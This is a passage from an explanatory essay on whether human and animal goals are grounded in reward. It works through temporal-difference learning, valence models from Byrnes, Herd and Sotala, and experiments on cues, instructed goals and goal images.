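The animal never eats at A, but A ends up worth 0.81 because it leads to B, which leads to C, which leads to food. The grounding claim holds in this small system, because if the food had never come, every error and every value would have been 0.

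Suppose the food disappears after the values have settled. On the first trial without it, the error at C is 0 − 1 = −1, so C drops to 0.5. B and A keep their values on that trial because the animal had already left them when the food failed to appear. Over later trials, the drop spreads back to B and then to A, just as the gain did.

| Trials without food | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
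| 2 | 0.81 | 0.675 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.125 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.001 |

After three trials without food, A is worth more than five times as much as C, so the animal would still readily start the walk even though the last stage hardly attracts it. After ten trials, little value remains anywhere.

*Optimistic Risk Perception in the Temporal Difference error* (2014) notes that the starting values in such systems are typically arbitrary, so they don't have to be 0. A programmer could set A's value to 5, and the agent would then seek out A before it had ever received a reward. But without any reward, the same arithmetic would bring that value down to 0, so under this rule an agent can't keep a value that isn't grounded in reward.

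TD learning describes simple learning in animals well. According to *Approximating the Manifold Structure of Attributed Incentive Salience* (2021), the TD error closely approximates a signal from neurons that release dopamine. McClure and colleagues first used TD learning in 2003 to model incentive salience, the psychologists' term for the pull that a cue such as the smell of a bakery can have. But Seth Herd, in *Human preferences as RL critic values*, points out that most of the good evidence comes from animals making short, easy predictions, such as expecting a food pellet three seconds after a red light. Herd, who has built computational models of the dopamine system, says that researchers have no direct data on how it handles abstract ideas.

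### From places to thoughts

Byrnes applies a variant of the rule to thoughts, which the brain keeps or drops according to their valence. In the introduction to his valence series, he compares this to a bacterium that keeps swimming in one direction while things go well and tumbles into a new direction when they don't.

A thought can get its valence from an innate drive that is acting at that moment or from the critic's learned guess. What an innate drive rewards depends on the body's needs. In *Neural networks with motivation* (2019), the simplest formula for the reward that a rat gets from salt is

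perceived reward = μ·r,

where r is the amount of salt and μ depends on the rat's needs. Normally μ is −1 and salt is unpleasant. In a rat deprived of salt, μ is +1 and the same salt is rewarding.

The learned guess depends on the valences of similar past thoughts and on what has tended to follow them. If opening Twitter has often led straight to a "like", the idea of opening it takes on some of the valence of the like. Byrnes thinks the same thing happens when one thought often leads to another, even if nothing changes in the outside world. An abstract idea could gain value this way, since people rarely encounter justice the way a rat encounters a lever, but the thought of justice often leads to other thoughts. *A Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning Theory of Emotion* (2018) similarly proposes that emotions are manifestations of TD processing and can arise from evaluating imagined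 or remembered events as well as present ones. Both proposals are conjectures that extend the animal findings.

A learned guess can't fully explain wanting, even in rats. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) cites an experiment in which rats deprived of salt started to want it before they had tasted it in that state. All their earlier experience of intense salt had been bad, so a critic that only averaged past rewards would have steered them away from it. Their brains must have recalculated its value from their present need. The step-by-step chain is therefore too simple, although wanting is still grounded here because the need for salt is innate.

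Ideas may also make the chain much shorter. In *The "long-term predictor", and TD learning*, a post he revised in 2024, Byrnes describes feeling cold downstairs and deciding to fetch a sweater from upstairs. The climb takes thirty seconds and brings no reward. But the thought "I'm getting my sweater" stays in his mind the whole way, so his brain can link the thought to the warmth in one step, without working back stair by stair. With the numbers used above, a thought that lasted from A to the food would be worth 0.5 after one trial, whereas A itself was still worth 0 after two. A person can hold an idea in mind on and off for years, which may be why long projects keep their appeal.

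Byrnes also departs from the textbook rule, in which the agent adds each reward to its prediction of later ones. He thinks the brain works more like a switch. When innate circuits have clear evidence that something good or bad is happening, they override the brain's guess about the current thought's value. Otherwise they accept the guess, which then also serves as the target for learning, so the error is 0 and the value doesn't change as long as the thought stays the same. This matters for abstract goals, since a value in this model doesn't fade merely because no reward arrives. It changes when an override contradicts it, or when the thought gives way to one with a different value.

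Byrnes's example is a story from the therapist David Burns, who was afraid of heights at school. A teacher told him to stand on top of a 12-foot ladder until the fear went away. He stood there terrified for more than ten minutes, and then the fear suddenly vanished for good. Byrnes suggests that the prediction of danger kept confirming itself until an innate circuit cancelled the alarm because nothing was happening, and the resulting error retrained the prediction. He admits that this is very speculative. He prefers the switch mainly because a stubbed toe that hurts for forty seconds doesn't seem twice as bad afterwards as one that hurts for twenty, which is hard to explain if the system adds up rewards. But he concedes that the adding version could produce the same result with a more complicated reward function.

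Some laboratory evidence on people fits the idea that learned likings last. *The influence of extinction and counterconditioning procedures on operant evaluative conditioning* reports that preferences people learned through association did not fade when the pairings stopped, and that earlier research had found the same. This is the opposite of what happens to A, B and C in the textbook chain. It suggests that a person can go on wanting something long after the rewards that made it attractive have ended. It doesn't confirm the switch, because there are other possible explanations. For example, memory may record how often two things occurred together but not how often they occurred apart.

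Byrnes thinks it should seem almost tautological that people do things exactly when the thought of doing them has positive valence. If someone does something she dreads, some aspect of it must have motivated her, even if only the prospect of getting it over with. This resembles Dewey's utility function, which fits every agent by definition. The claims that could turn out false are that the brain has a single signal with this role, and that its values derive from innate drives. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* sympathetically describes the wider picture behind these claims, in which one part of the brain learns from experience while another steers it. That picture assumes that the cortex starts without ready-made knowledge. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, Byrnes expects most evolutionary psychologists to disagree. If they are right, some concepts might be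 attractive from birth.

### The parts of a thought

A concept such as justice is usually only part of a thought. To explain how it affects the whole, Byrnes suggests that the valence of a thought is roughly a weighted average of the valences of its parts:

valence ≈ w₁·v₁ + w₂·v₂ + … + wₙ·vₙ

Here v₁ is the valence of the first part, and the weight w₁ depends on how much attention the person gives that part. Suppose someone is thinking of going to the gym. Keeping her New Year's resolution has a valence of 0.6, and the noise and cold of the gym have a valence of −0.4. If she gives both equal attention, the thought has a valence of 0.5·0.6 + 0.5·(−0.4) = 0.1, and she goes. If three quarters of her attention is on the noise and cold, the thought has a valence of 0.25·0.6 + 0.75·(−0.4) = −0.15, and she stays at home, even though the gym hasn't changed and she has learned nothing new about it.

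Byrnes calls the valence of a concept a learned heuristic. If "justice" has positive valence for someone, the more a plan seems to involve justice, the more it appeals to her, even if she has never considered that plan. This explains how one attractive concept could motivate many different actions. It also explains how people who agree on every policy can still argue heatedly about whether to be for or against "capitalism", since they disagree about the valence of the word.

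Simply adding up the values of a thought's parts can make an attractive thought come out as unattractive. If someone hates traffic, adding "traffic" to a thought should make it less attractive, but she likes the thought of avoiding traffic. People also enjoy thinking about an enemy's defeat, and they enjoy it more the more they dislike the enemy.

Byrnes rewrote his answer in June 2026. He now applies the rule only to the learned guess, not to a thought's actual valence. He thinks innate social drives override the guess when someone imagines an enemy's defeat, so the sum no longer determines the result. When someone thinks of avoiding traffic, she may mostly be picturing clear roads, which she likes, or she may switch between anxiety about the traffic and relief that it isn't there. He says the matter is complicated and that he may not have worked out all the details.

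Experiments on quick, indirect measures of liking give mixed support to this distinction. *Effects of Nodal Distance on Conditioned Stimulus Valences Across Time* describes one that paired cartoon images with pleasant or unpleasant sounds and words. Some images appeared just before the sound or word, and others as it ended. When asked directly, participants preferred images that had signalled the end of something unpleasant to images that had signalled the end of something pleasant. But on the indirect measures, images paired with something unpleasant always came out as negative, even if they had signalled its end. One would expect this if the learned guess adds up associations and ignores how the associated things are related.

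*A Patchier Picture Still* describes an experiment in which Gawronski and colleagues taught participants to associate some unfamiliar faces with good things and others with bad things. They then showed participants a second set of faces and said whether the people in the first set liked or disliked them. Participants preferred the faces that bad people disliked, even on an indirect measure, as if they reasoned that an enemy's enemy is a friend. Those faces had two negative associations, so simply adding the associations together would have made them unattractive.

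Byrnes could answer that a social drive overrode the guess in the second experiment. But unless he can say in advance when overrides happen, this answer would fit almost any result. Additivity is probably a useful rough description of how associations affect motivation, but nobody has shown that the brain calculates this way. The grounding claim doesn't depend on additivity, because a brain could combine the parts of a thought by a more complicated rule and still get all their values from innate drives.

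### How "my utility" could gain value

Nobody is born wanting to maximise utility. Suppose the woman who is saving for a house first hears the phrase "my utility" in an evening class on decision theory. At first the phrase is worth about 0 to her. Then the teacher asks her to put numbers on her preferences, and she gives owning the house a 1. After that, the thought of high utility tends to remind her of the house.

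If the thought of the house has a value of 0.8, the TD rule can be applied to her train of thought. With the same γ and α as before, the first time that "my utility" leads to "the house", the error is 0.9·0.8 − 0 = 0.72, and the phrase's value rises to 0.36. It rises to 0.54 the second time and 0.63 the third, approaching a limit of 0.72. All of this could happen in the classroom, without any progress toward the house. But if the phrase reminds her half of the time of an exam that she dreads, with a value of −0.4, its value will settle around 0.9·(0.5·0.8 − 0.5·0.4) = 0.18.

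The phrase could also gain value in other ways. If her classmates admire people who talk about utility, she may enjoy their approval whenever she uses the word. Byrnes includes a drive to feel liked or admired among the innate drives, so this would be a primary reward. If she works out expected utilities before making decisions and the decisions go well, good results will follow her thoughts about utility. The word also sounds like "useful", which she already likes. The effect can also run in the other direction, because Byrnes thinks ideas that repeatedly call each other to mind tend to end up with similar valences. If she finds the calculations tedious, the house may become slightly less attractive to her.

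The experimental evidence for this kind of spreading is good, though it concerns simple likes and dislikes. *Examining the impact of distance as a contextual cue in evaluative conditioning* (Hughes, Mattavelli and De Houwer, 2018) reports five preregistered studies with 747 participants. In all five, pairing neutral things with things participants already liked or disliked changed their liking of the neutral ones, on both direct and indirect measures. *Dissociations between Learning Phenomena do Not Necessitate Multiple Learning Processes* reports that merely telling people about upcoming pairings can also affect their liking. Neither finding shows that a pairing would lead someone to give up holidays for years in pursuit of a life goal, so extending the effect that far remains a conjecture.

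Suppose the teacher invents a quantity called zeta, the number of vowels a person speaks in a day, and tells the class to maximise it. The woman understands this and could raise her zeta. But the thought of zeta brings no reward and leads only to thoughts of vowels, which are worth about 0 to her. The error is therefore 0 + 0.9·0 − 0 = 0, so the thought's value stays the same however often she repeats "I want to maximise zeta". The belt-loop rule has the same problem.

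A new objective probably starts with a value close to 0, but not exactly 0. The listener may be curious about zeta, want to please the teacher, or have a general liking for maximising things, and each of these links zeta to something that already motivates her. If the teacher had defined zeta as the number of happy days in her daughter's life, it would have had considerable value to her at once, because thinking about zeta would have meant thinking about her daughter. A declaration can therefore make even a new objective motivating immediately, if the listener learns from it that the objective is connected to something she wants.

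She can also overestimate how much the new objective moves her. Byrnes distinguishes the actual valence of a thought from a valence that someone merely imagines. Only the actual valence keeps a thought in mind and turns it into action. A man who says he would be incredibly angry in some situation may have only a slightly raised heart rate as he says it. Similarly, the woman might vividly imagine being devoted to zeta while having little motivation to act on it.

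### A critic for abstract ideas

Herd's account is close to Byrnes's but puts more weight on the critic. He proposes that human preferences may largely be the output of a critic like those in advanced reinforcement learning programs, but working from better and more abstract concepts. In the most extreme version of his hypothesis, when someone says she values freedom, her concept of freedom triggers the release of dopamine. The same critic would also value a small subgoal, such as breaking a programming problem into pieces, so there would be no sharp line between a person's deepest values and her next useful step.

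Herd raises a problem with his own account. If merely thinking about freedom produced a reward signal, people could reward themselves all day by thinking about it, and they would not survive for long. He thinks the critic learns to distinguish imagining freedom from making a plan that will bring it about. Critics in rodents can learn comparable distinctions, such as that a red light predicts food except when a blue light comes on with it.

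One reader doubted this, arguing that such an open-ended critic would be too easy to short-circuit unless its values were strongly based in survival. Even a critic based on social approval, the reader added, could lead to groups whose members just keep admiring one another. Herd replied that reality would correct the critic. Someone who spends the afternoon daydreaming about meat will be hungry in the evening, and someone who loses his job because he argues about freedom on the internet may come to value those arguments less. Herd also thinks imagined rewards must have a weaker effect than real ones.

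The textbook rule partly supports Herd's reply. If a daydream has a value of 1 and leads only back to itself, each round produces an error of 0.9·1 − 1 = −0.1, and the daydream gradually loses its value. In Byrnes's switch model, it would not lose value by itself, so an innate circuit would have to lower it, as in the ladder example. In both cases, something outside the thought has to limit its value. Herd's reply therefore supports grounding more than it supports the view he attributes to the neuroscientist Read Montague, that people can plug in essentially anything as a source of reward.

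Another reader objected that heroin would excite his reward system enormously, but he doesn't want any, so his preferences were not simply in the critic. Herd answered that the critic also evaluates the consequences a person predicts. Heroin may seem attractive to someone who thinks only of its immediate effect, but if he also thinks of withdrawal and a ruined life, the critic gives those a very negative value. Herd agreed, though, that some behaviour is habitual and may not involve the critic at all until it is over.

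### Values that outlast their rewards

Sotala focuses more on how a concept comes to matter for its own sake. He defines human values as concepts that summarise situations in which a person has previously received rewards. Suppose one situation brings a reward, and four others each lead to it in a single step. He expects an animal to develop a common concept for those four, because they are similar in the way that matters for getting the reward. The concept then acquires affect (a positive or negative feeling), and the person comes to value it and the situations it covers.

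His evidence from AI is a DeepMind program that learned to play 49 Atari games. When researchers examined how the program represented Space Invaders, they found that it had placed situations of similar value close together, even when they looked different on the screen. His evidence from people is that feelings spread. For example, someone who is afraid of snakes may start by refusing trips to the zoo, then become anxious whenever somebody might invite her to one. These findings show that value can shape how a learner groups situations, but not that a person's concept of justice formed in this way.

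Sotala distinguishes intrinsic values, which people keep even after losing the original source of reward, from instrumental values, which lose their appeal when the reward stops. The textbook chain produces only instrumental values, because A has no value once it stops leading to food. If Sotala is right about intrinsic values, the brain must have some way to preserve a value that no longer predicts reward, and Byrnes's switch is one candidate. The woman might then still love saving after she buys the house. Her love of saving would still be based on past rewards, though no present reward would support it.

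The primary rewards that start this process may be more varied than food and warmth. Sotala describes simulations by Singh and colleagues in which agents could do nothing useful for survival during the first half of their lives. The agents that did best overall had a reward function that made them enjoy practising simple skills in that period, because they needed those skills later. Evolution could therefore have made play and curiosity rewarding in themselves. If it did, a mathematician's interest in an abstract problem might come fairly directly from an innate drive, without a long chain of associations leading back to food.

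Sotala identifies values mainly with liking, although experiments show that wanting and liking can occur separately, and he calls this choice a preliminary conjecture. He also acknowledges that the framework isn't specific enough to make new predictions and doesn't fully explain why people act against what they want to want, and that the brain may have several reinforcement learning systems instead of one.

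### Goals that come from culture

Beren Millidge accepts that the brain learns from reward but gives culture a much larger role. He thinks the cortex forms concepts such as honesty and duty by learning to predict the world, including what other people say and do. Culture determines which concepts a person acquires and which of them she groups with "good". Once she has enough food, warmth and safety, strong primary rewards become rare, and many ways of life would satisfy her basic needs equally well. In his view, cultural concepts then guide her. He presents all this as speculation that goes far beyond the evidence and is almost certainly wrong in places.

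In the first way, an agent plans directly from its world model without consulting its reward system. Suppose a nurse at the end of a shift sees a visitor who is lost. Her world model includes a detailed picture of what a good nurse does. When she considers what to do, the model predicts that a good nurse would walk him to the right ward. She then walks him there, without needing to estimate how rewarding the walk will be.

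In the second way, the cortex influences the reward signal itself. Brain areas that evaluate rewards receive input from the cortex, so Millidge suggests that a concept such as honesty could produce a reward of its own, which would then train the rest of the system. If keeping honesty in mind produced a reward of 0.1 at every step, its value V would settle where V = 0.1 + 0.9·V, which gives V = 1, and would stay there without any food or praise. Primary rewards may have helped to make honesty attractive, so this route is compatible with grounding as a claim about how the value began. But the value would no longer depend on them, and the system would run the risk Herd described of rewarding itself for thinking.

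The first route challenges grounding more seriously. If the nurse acts on a prediction about good nurses, the goal guides her without having any learned value. She gets its content from culture, and it influences her through the way she makes plans.

A defender of grounding can ask why she acts on that prediction when she could just as easily predict what a lazy nurse would do. Byrnes similarly argues that a world model can represent getting out of bed and staying in it equally well, so something else must determine which one a person does. Perhaps the nurse follows the example of good nurses because doing so has brought her approval. Reward would then explain her readiness to do what people expect of a nurse, while culture would determine what they expect. This is a weaker form of grounding, because it puts few limits on the content of her goals. If she had grown up where good nurses were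 always careful to wear trousers with an even number of belt loops, she might do the same without ever having found belt loops attractive.

Byrnes defends the stronger claim that every human desire derives from the brain's reward function. He argues that if programmers set the reward of MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, to 0 in every situation, it would make random moves forever and never start fighting for justice. He also notes that researchers have found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that control parenting and sociability, and he expects the same to be true of people. The rodent findings are good evidence that some social motives are innate. The MuZero example shows that a system that learns only from reward needs some reward, as in the chain of A, B and C. It doesn't count against Millidge's first route, because MuZero doesn't learn by predicting how people behave.

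The main question is whether a human brain can turn a prediction about behaviour directly into behaviour. Byrnes accepts that language models do something like this, since he thinks their abilities come overwhelmingly from imitating human text. But he considers that process profoundly different from how people imitate one another, and from anything else in biology. In his view, a person copies someone because she wants to, for example because she admires him, and that desire comes from her innate drives. The question would be hard to settle by experiment, because people almost always meet some approval or disapproval while learning a social norm.

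## Experiments on tokens, information and instructed goals

Experiments on animals avoid part of this difficulty, because a laboratory can control nearly everything an animal has learned about an object. In 1936 the psychologist John Wolfe reported that chimpanzees would work for tokens they could later put into a machine to get food. The tokens had no innate appeal, so the chimpanzees must have learned to want them, as the grounding claim requires. They may have come to find the tokens attractive in themselves, or they may have treated them purely as a means to food.

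### Cues that outlast the food

Rigoli (2026), in *On the origin of the reward function*, describes an experiment that tests whether rats value a cue for itself or only because it predicts a reward. Parkinson and colleagues (2005) trained rats to associate a visual cue with sugar water. They then made the rats dislike sugar water by giving it to them with lithium chloride, which makes rats sick. Finally, they provided a lever that produced the cue but no sugar water. Rats that valued the cue only because it predicted sugar water should have ignored the lever. The rats kept pressing it, and Rigoli concludes that they had come to value the cue for itself.

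The temporal-difference rule makes this result less surprising. The sickness came with the sugar water, not the cue, so the cue's stored value did not change, just as place A kept its value for the first two trials without food.

In an older experiment by Rescorla (1980), animals learned that a visual cue preceded food, and then that a tone preceded the visual cue, with no food in this second stage. When the food later lost its value, they lost their learned reaction to the visual cue but still reacted to the tone. Rigoli infers that the further a learned reward is from the original one, the less it depends on the original's current value. He adds that nobody has yet tested whether animals would also press a lever for the tone after the food loses its value.

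These results favour reading "grounded in reward" as a claim about how a goal originated rather than what the agent seeks now. The rats became interested in the cue because of sugar water, but they kept working for the cue when they no longer wanted sugar water. If a rat can do this, a person whose love of justice began with her parents' approval needn't be seeking approval now.

Animals eventually stop working for a cue if it keeps appearing without any innate reward. B. F. Skinner conjectured that things like money and praise become especially valuable because people associate them with several kinds of innate reward. This might have explained why some abstract goals are so strong, but according to Rigoli, experiments have given the conjecture at best modest support. Rigoli also offers an explanation, which he calls speculative, of how someone might come to value an abstraction such as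 respecting tradition. She might learn through other people's approval to like religious services, traditional clothes and deferring to her parents, and then infer what they have in common.

Recordings from single neurons show part of the mechanism. Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague argued in 1997 that dopamine neurons in monkeys signal something like the temporal-difference error. The neurons first responded to unexpected juice. Once the monkeys had learned that a cue preceded the juice, the neurons responded to the cue instead, and they fired less than usual if the juice then failed to arrive. Seth Herd notes in *Human preferences as RL critic values* that the size of the response also roughly matches the error. If a light predicts food only half of the time, the light and the food, when it comes, each produce about half as much dopamine as a fully reliable light would. But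 the response also depends on recent experience. If an animal has recently received ten pellets, it releases only about four tenths as much dopamine for four pellets as it would if four were the most it had ever received in the experiment. Herd takes this to mean that people don't maximise any single quantity.

### Puzzles, information and approval

All these experiments started from food or drink, but around 1950 Harry Harlow found that monkeys would repeatedly take apart mechanical puzzles even though he gave them no food for it. He proposed that they had a drive to manipulate things, separate from hunger. This finding is evidence against any theory that derives all motivation from bodily needs. It is compatible with Steven Byrnes's version of grounding, which allows for hundreds of innate drives, but it shows that a defender of grounding may have to add drives to the list to account for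 new experiments.

In an experiment by Ethan Bromberg-Martin and Okihide Hikosaka (2009), monkeys preferred to receive advance information about an upcoming water reward. As Herd describes it, their dopamine neurons responded when the information was about to arrive, even though it couldn't change the amount of water or the chance of getting it.

The textbook rule doesn't predict this preference. If water worth 1 arrives on half of the trials and we ignore discounting, a monkey that sees an uninformative sign is in a situation worth 0.5. A monkey that sees an informative sign is in a situation worth either 1 or 0, with equal probability, which also averages 0.5. The two signs should be equally attractive. Either information is rewarding in itself, or the monkeys had learned elsewhere that knowing things early tends to bring more reward, and carried this over to a case where it didn't. Both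 explanations are compatible with grounding, but only the second traces the value of information back to other rewards.

The same question arises about approval. Herd cites a brain-imaging study by Wake and Izuma (2017), which found that social and monetary rewards produce a common pattern of activity in the human striatum, a region that receives much of the brain's dopamine. This supports the idea that being admired can work as a reward. But nobody is born wanting money, so a response that approval shares with money can't show that approval is an innate reward. Herd told a reader that he had looked a good deal and knew of no hard evidence that curiosity and social approval are primary rewards. Rigoli thinks the evidence is stronger, because very young children in every culture studied seek closeness and shared attention with adults, and many show curiosity when it brings them no other benefit.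 He is probably right that children this young haven't learned these motives through a long chain of associations. But the people whose attention a one-year-old wants have already fed and comforted her for many months, so she may have learned to want it in a simpler way.

### Who supplies an animal's reward function

When a program learns a video game, its designers decide what counts as reward, usually the score. In *Where does value come from?*, Juechems and Summerfield point out that nothing in nature provides an animal with such a score. The animal senses the taste of an apple and the warmth of an embrace through its ordinary senses, and has to work out for itself that they are good. The paper calls this the reward paradox.

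The usual view is that evolution designed the reward function. Juechems and Summerfield accept this for needs such as hunger and fatigue, but they doubt that fixed circuits can explain everything that changes a thing's value. For example, a hamburger may be worth less to someone nervous before an exam, and even less to a committed vegetarian.

They propose that an animal represents both its current state and a desired state, or setpoint, and that reward is the progress it makes from one to the other:

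reward = distance to the setpoint before − distance to the setpoint after.

If an animal is 3 units short of both food and water, its straight-line distance from the setpoint is √(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.24. One unit of each reduces the distance to √(2² + 2²) ≈ 2.83, and the reward is the drop of 1.41. Two units of water and no food reduce it to √(3² + 1²) ≈ 3.16, a reward of only 1.08. If the animal weren't thirsty to begin with, the same two units of water would take it past the setpoint for water and increase its distance from 3 to about 3.61, a reward of −0.61.

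Juechems and Summerfield suggest that people also learn setpoints for things like financial stability and moral worth. Their evidence is that people work tirelessly at tasks whose only apparent reward is finishing them, such as climbing a mountain, and sometimes continue even when they know that finishing will leave them worse off.

In their proposal, having a goal makes progress toward it rewarding, which reverses the order in Byrnes's account. If the man in the shop could acquire a setpoint of zero odd-looped trousers, throwing out each odd pair would be rewarding, without any prior link between belt loops and approval. Whether he could depends on how people acquire setpoints, and in particular on whether an instruction is enough.

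### Choosing the worst on request

Most experiments on choice can't distinguish the effect of reward from the effect of an instruction, because experimenters nearly always ask participants to pick what they like best. *Goal congruency dominates reward value in accounting for behavioral and neural correlates* (Frömer, Dean Wolf and Shenhav, 2019) separated the two by sometimes asking for the least preferred option. Participants first rated consumer products from 0 to 10 by how much they would like to have them. They then saw sets of four products, and picked the one they most preferred in one block of trials and the one they least preferred in another. Thirty people made 120 choices each, and another thirty made 144 each in a brain scanner.

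When a set of products is more attractive, people choose the best one faster but the worst one more slowly. Researchers had generally assumed that the prospect of reward speeds people up, but that would make both choices faster. In the first study, the coefficient relating a set's average attractiveness to response time was −0.33 when participants chose the best product and +0.42 when they chose the worst. In the second study, the coefficients were −0.39 and +0.38. The same reversal appeared in a follow-up in which participants received one of the products, so it wasn't due to the choices being hypothetical.

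The scans gave a similar result. Frömer and her co-authors looked at the ventral striatum and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which earlier studies had identified as the brain's value network. Activity there was higher the better the chosen product fit the current instruction compared with the other products. They found no activity anywhere in the brain that rose with how much more rewarding the chosen product was than the rest.

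Suppose one of the four products is a hideous mug. When the task is to find the worst product, the mug is an excellent answer, and the value network responds as if it were a good option. But the participant still doesn't want it. When Frömer and colleagues asked people how much they liked each set as a whole, their answers depended on how rewarding the products were, not on how well they fitted the instruction. The value network also tracked the overall reward in a set, whichever instruction was given.

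This is good evidence that an instruction can immediately control what people choose. It refutes the crude theory that people are always drawn to whichever available option has the highest learned value. But it doesn't show that the participants acquired a new desire. They could be picking hideous mugs because they wanted to do the task properly, a motive they brought with them. The researchers note that a choice that clearly fits the instruction also tends to feel easy and inspire confidence, and that both feelings are pleasant and have been linked to the same network in other studies.

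*How usefulness shapes neural representations during goal-directed behavior* describes a related experiment in which 30 people rated how useful 120 items would be for starting a fire and for anchoring a boat. Ratings for the two goals barely correlated with each other (0.12) or with the items' estimated price (−0.06 for the fire and 0.17 for the boat). People can therefore evaluate items by a goal they have just received without relying on the items' usual price.

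### Images named as goals

In a harder test, McDougle, Ballard and colleagues (2021) used behavioural experiments and brain imaging to study whether an outcome that means nothing to people can reinforce their behaviour simply because somebody has named it as the goal (*Executive Function Assigns Value to Novel Goal-Congruent Outcomes*). The preprint, *Executive function supports single-shot endowment of value to arbitrary transient goals*, describes the goals as abstract fractal images that participants saw only once. These images could take the place of rewards in learning and produced reward-like signals in dopamine circuits.

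McDougle's participants needed only one look at each image and a label, far less exposure than monkeys had when learning to value similar images. In an experiment described in *Primate ventral striatum maintains neural representations of the value*, two monkeys learned the values of 261 and 312 fractals by looking at each one and then receiving water or nothing (or, for one monkey, sometimes a puff of air). They repeated each set over more than four days.

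But the labelled images didn't work as well as ordinary points. Molinaro and Collins measured the difference and tried to explain it in *Human hacks and bugs in the recruitment of reward systems*. Participants had to learn which of three keys went with each of six pictures. In some blocks, the right key produced "+1" and a wrong key produced "+0". In the others, each trial began with two fractals, one labelled "Goal" and the other "Nongoal", and the right key then produced the goal image without its label. The two fractals changed on every trial in the first experiment and stayed the same throughout the second.

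| | People | Correct with points | Correct with goal images |
|---|---|---|---|
| New goal image on every trial | 90 | 79% | 65% |
| Same goal image throughout | 93 | 79% | 76% |

Since guessing would give about 33%, people clearly learned from the goal images. They rarely failed to recognise a goal image when it appeared, so forgetting which image was the goal explains little of the gap. Much of the gap seems to come from the limits of working memory, which holds the information people are currently using. Remembering a new goal on every trial leaves less room for remembering the keys. But a small gap remained when the goal never changed, and participants said that getting a goal image felt less rewarding than getting a point. Molinaro and Collins suggest that participants may have been less committed to the images.

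The points weren't worth anything either, because the students received course credit for their time. The points' advantage probably came from the students' years of playing games and taking tests in which a higher number was better. In this respect, the points resemble Wolfe's tokens after the machine has stopped accepting them. People can use an arbitrary image as if it were a reward, but a history of reward still seems to help.

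In *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning*, the same researchers (Molinaro and Collins, 2026) studied how an arbitrary goal becomes easier to use. They propose that people first hold the goal in working memory and then, if they can, reduce it to a simple rule, which moves into long-term memory. In an experiment with 54 students, they varied the number of pairs of goal and nongoal images in a block from one to four. Students learned less well as the number rose, even though each trial still involved only one pair.

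A second experiment with 51 students used coloured shapes that were either filled or empty. In one type of block, a single feature identified the goals. For example, every filled shape might be a goal. In the other type, students had to consider shape, colour and filling together. The number of goals and how often each appeared were the same in both, but students chose the right key an estimated 3 to 13 percentage points more often when a single feature identified the goals. By this standard, the belt-loop rule would be an easy objective to use, because students would only have to remember that even numbers are good.

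Molinaro and Collins add such outcomes to primary and learned rewards as a third class of reward, whose value comes from a person's current objective and not from past associations. Their view contradicts grounding more directly than anything else in these experiments. In one of their experiments, showing the goal images more often didn't by itself improve learning. It might have done so if the images had slowly gained value by being linked to success.

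That result concerns why some students learned better than others, though, not why they cared about the goal images at all, which is the question for grounding. A goal image also showed the student that she had pressed the right key, so she could learn from it without finding it attractive. The reward-like brain signals suggest that the image was more than information to her, but a person who likes being right would have such signals too. Liking is a more direct measure, and the results suggest that students learned to like the goal images. When one pair of images stayed in use throughout, students had no preference at first and gradually came to prefer the goal image. The label may have started this preference, but success at the task could well have strengthened it.

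### Being told that something is good

The instructions in these experiments set a task without claiming that fractals were good. The philosopher Peter Carruthers thinks such a claim can create value directly. In *A Domain-General Adaptation for Tribal Value-Acquisition*, he cites an experiment in which children heard statements about invented groups of people, such as "Squarefaces are good, Thinfaces are bad". The statements alone changed the children's attitudes on an indirect measure, but pairing the groups with pleasant or unpleasant things did not. In another experiment, a single short story about an unfamiliar group gave people attitudes that persisted through many rounds of training in the opposite direction. Children randomly given a green T-shirt immediately start to favour others in green.

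Carruthers explains this by evolution. For most of human history, someone who didn't share the tastes and norms of her tribe risked ridicule or exile, and learning them one reward at a time would have been too slow. He proposes an innate mechanism, apparently unique to humans, that turns a belief that something is good, bad, required or forbidden into a corresponding feeling. Other people's approval and disapproval can later strengthen the feeling. He argues that this mechanism and ordinary conditioning rely on largely different brain networks.

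If Carruthers is right, strict grounding is false for many human values, because they begin without any learning from reward. The mechanism would still be innate, so these values would trace back to evolution by another route. A defender of grounding could reply that children have learned since infancy that adults' warnings are worth heeding, so a trusted statement already has value for them. Carruthers thinks children pick up norms too quickly and reliably for this to be the explanation. Testing children can't easily settle the dispute, because those old enough to understand the statements have already been praised and scolded for years.

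His theory does suggest a different reading of the belt-loop conversation. Being told that an odd number of loops is bad should create a feeling in anyone who believes it, so the man may feel nothing because he doesn't believe it. A small child who heard the same thing from her mother might believe it and start to feel uneasy about trousers with an odd number of loops.

People hold some norms so strongly that they refuse to violate them for money. Gregory Berns and colleagues (2012) had people choose between opposed statements, some trivial and others moral, and later offered them money to sign a statement that contradicted their choice. They treated a value as sacred if the person refused the money. Sacred values engaged brain regions associated with following rules, and the activity did not fit the pattern expected from weighing costs against benefits. This is evidence against the view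 that people always act by comparing expected rewards, but it doesn't show how the values became sacred. Someone who refuses a bribe on principle, without any calculation, may still have acquired the principle through years of approval.

### Could any result count against grounding?

A defender of grounding can explain all the experiments with instructions in the same way. Rigoli outlines this defence with the example of a volunteer in a psychology experiment whose task is to read words and ignore their colours. The volunteer may place no value on reading the words, but may do it to feel capable, avoid boredom, be compliant or win the experimenter's admiration. A student who tries to get fractals may have the same motives and also want course credit.

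*Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain* (2014) gives a more detailed version of this idea, which distinguishes selecting a goal from pursuing it. People weigh costs and benefits carefully when selecting a goal, but once they are pursuing it, they mainly value progress toward it. On this hypothesis, a student might agree to the task for course credit and then care about fractals for the next half hour without thinking of the credit.

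This defence can explain any result, which makes the theory as empty as Dewey's utility function. If people pursue an instructed goal, a defender can say that they found obedience or success rewarding. If they ignore it, the defender can say that it wasn't rewarding enough, and if neither explanation fits, the defender can propose another innate drive. The charge of unfalsifiability is fair against anyone who names the hidden reward only after the experiment.

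This criticism is less fair if researchers name the motive beforehand. They could first measure how much each person cares about approval and about doing well at pointless tasks, perhaps by timing how long each person keeps at a puzzle when nobody is watching. If instructed goals motivate people because they want to obey and succeed, those who score low on both measures should learn little from a fractal labelled "Goal" but learn normally from food or money. If the label is enough by itself, the scores should make no difference.

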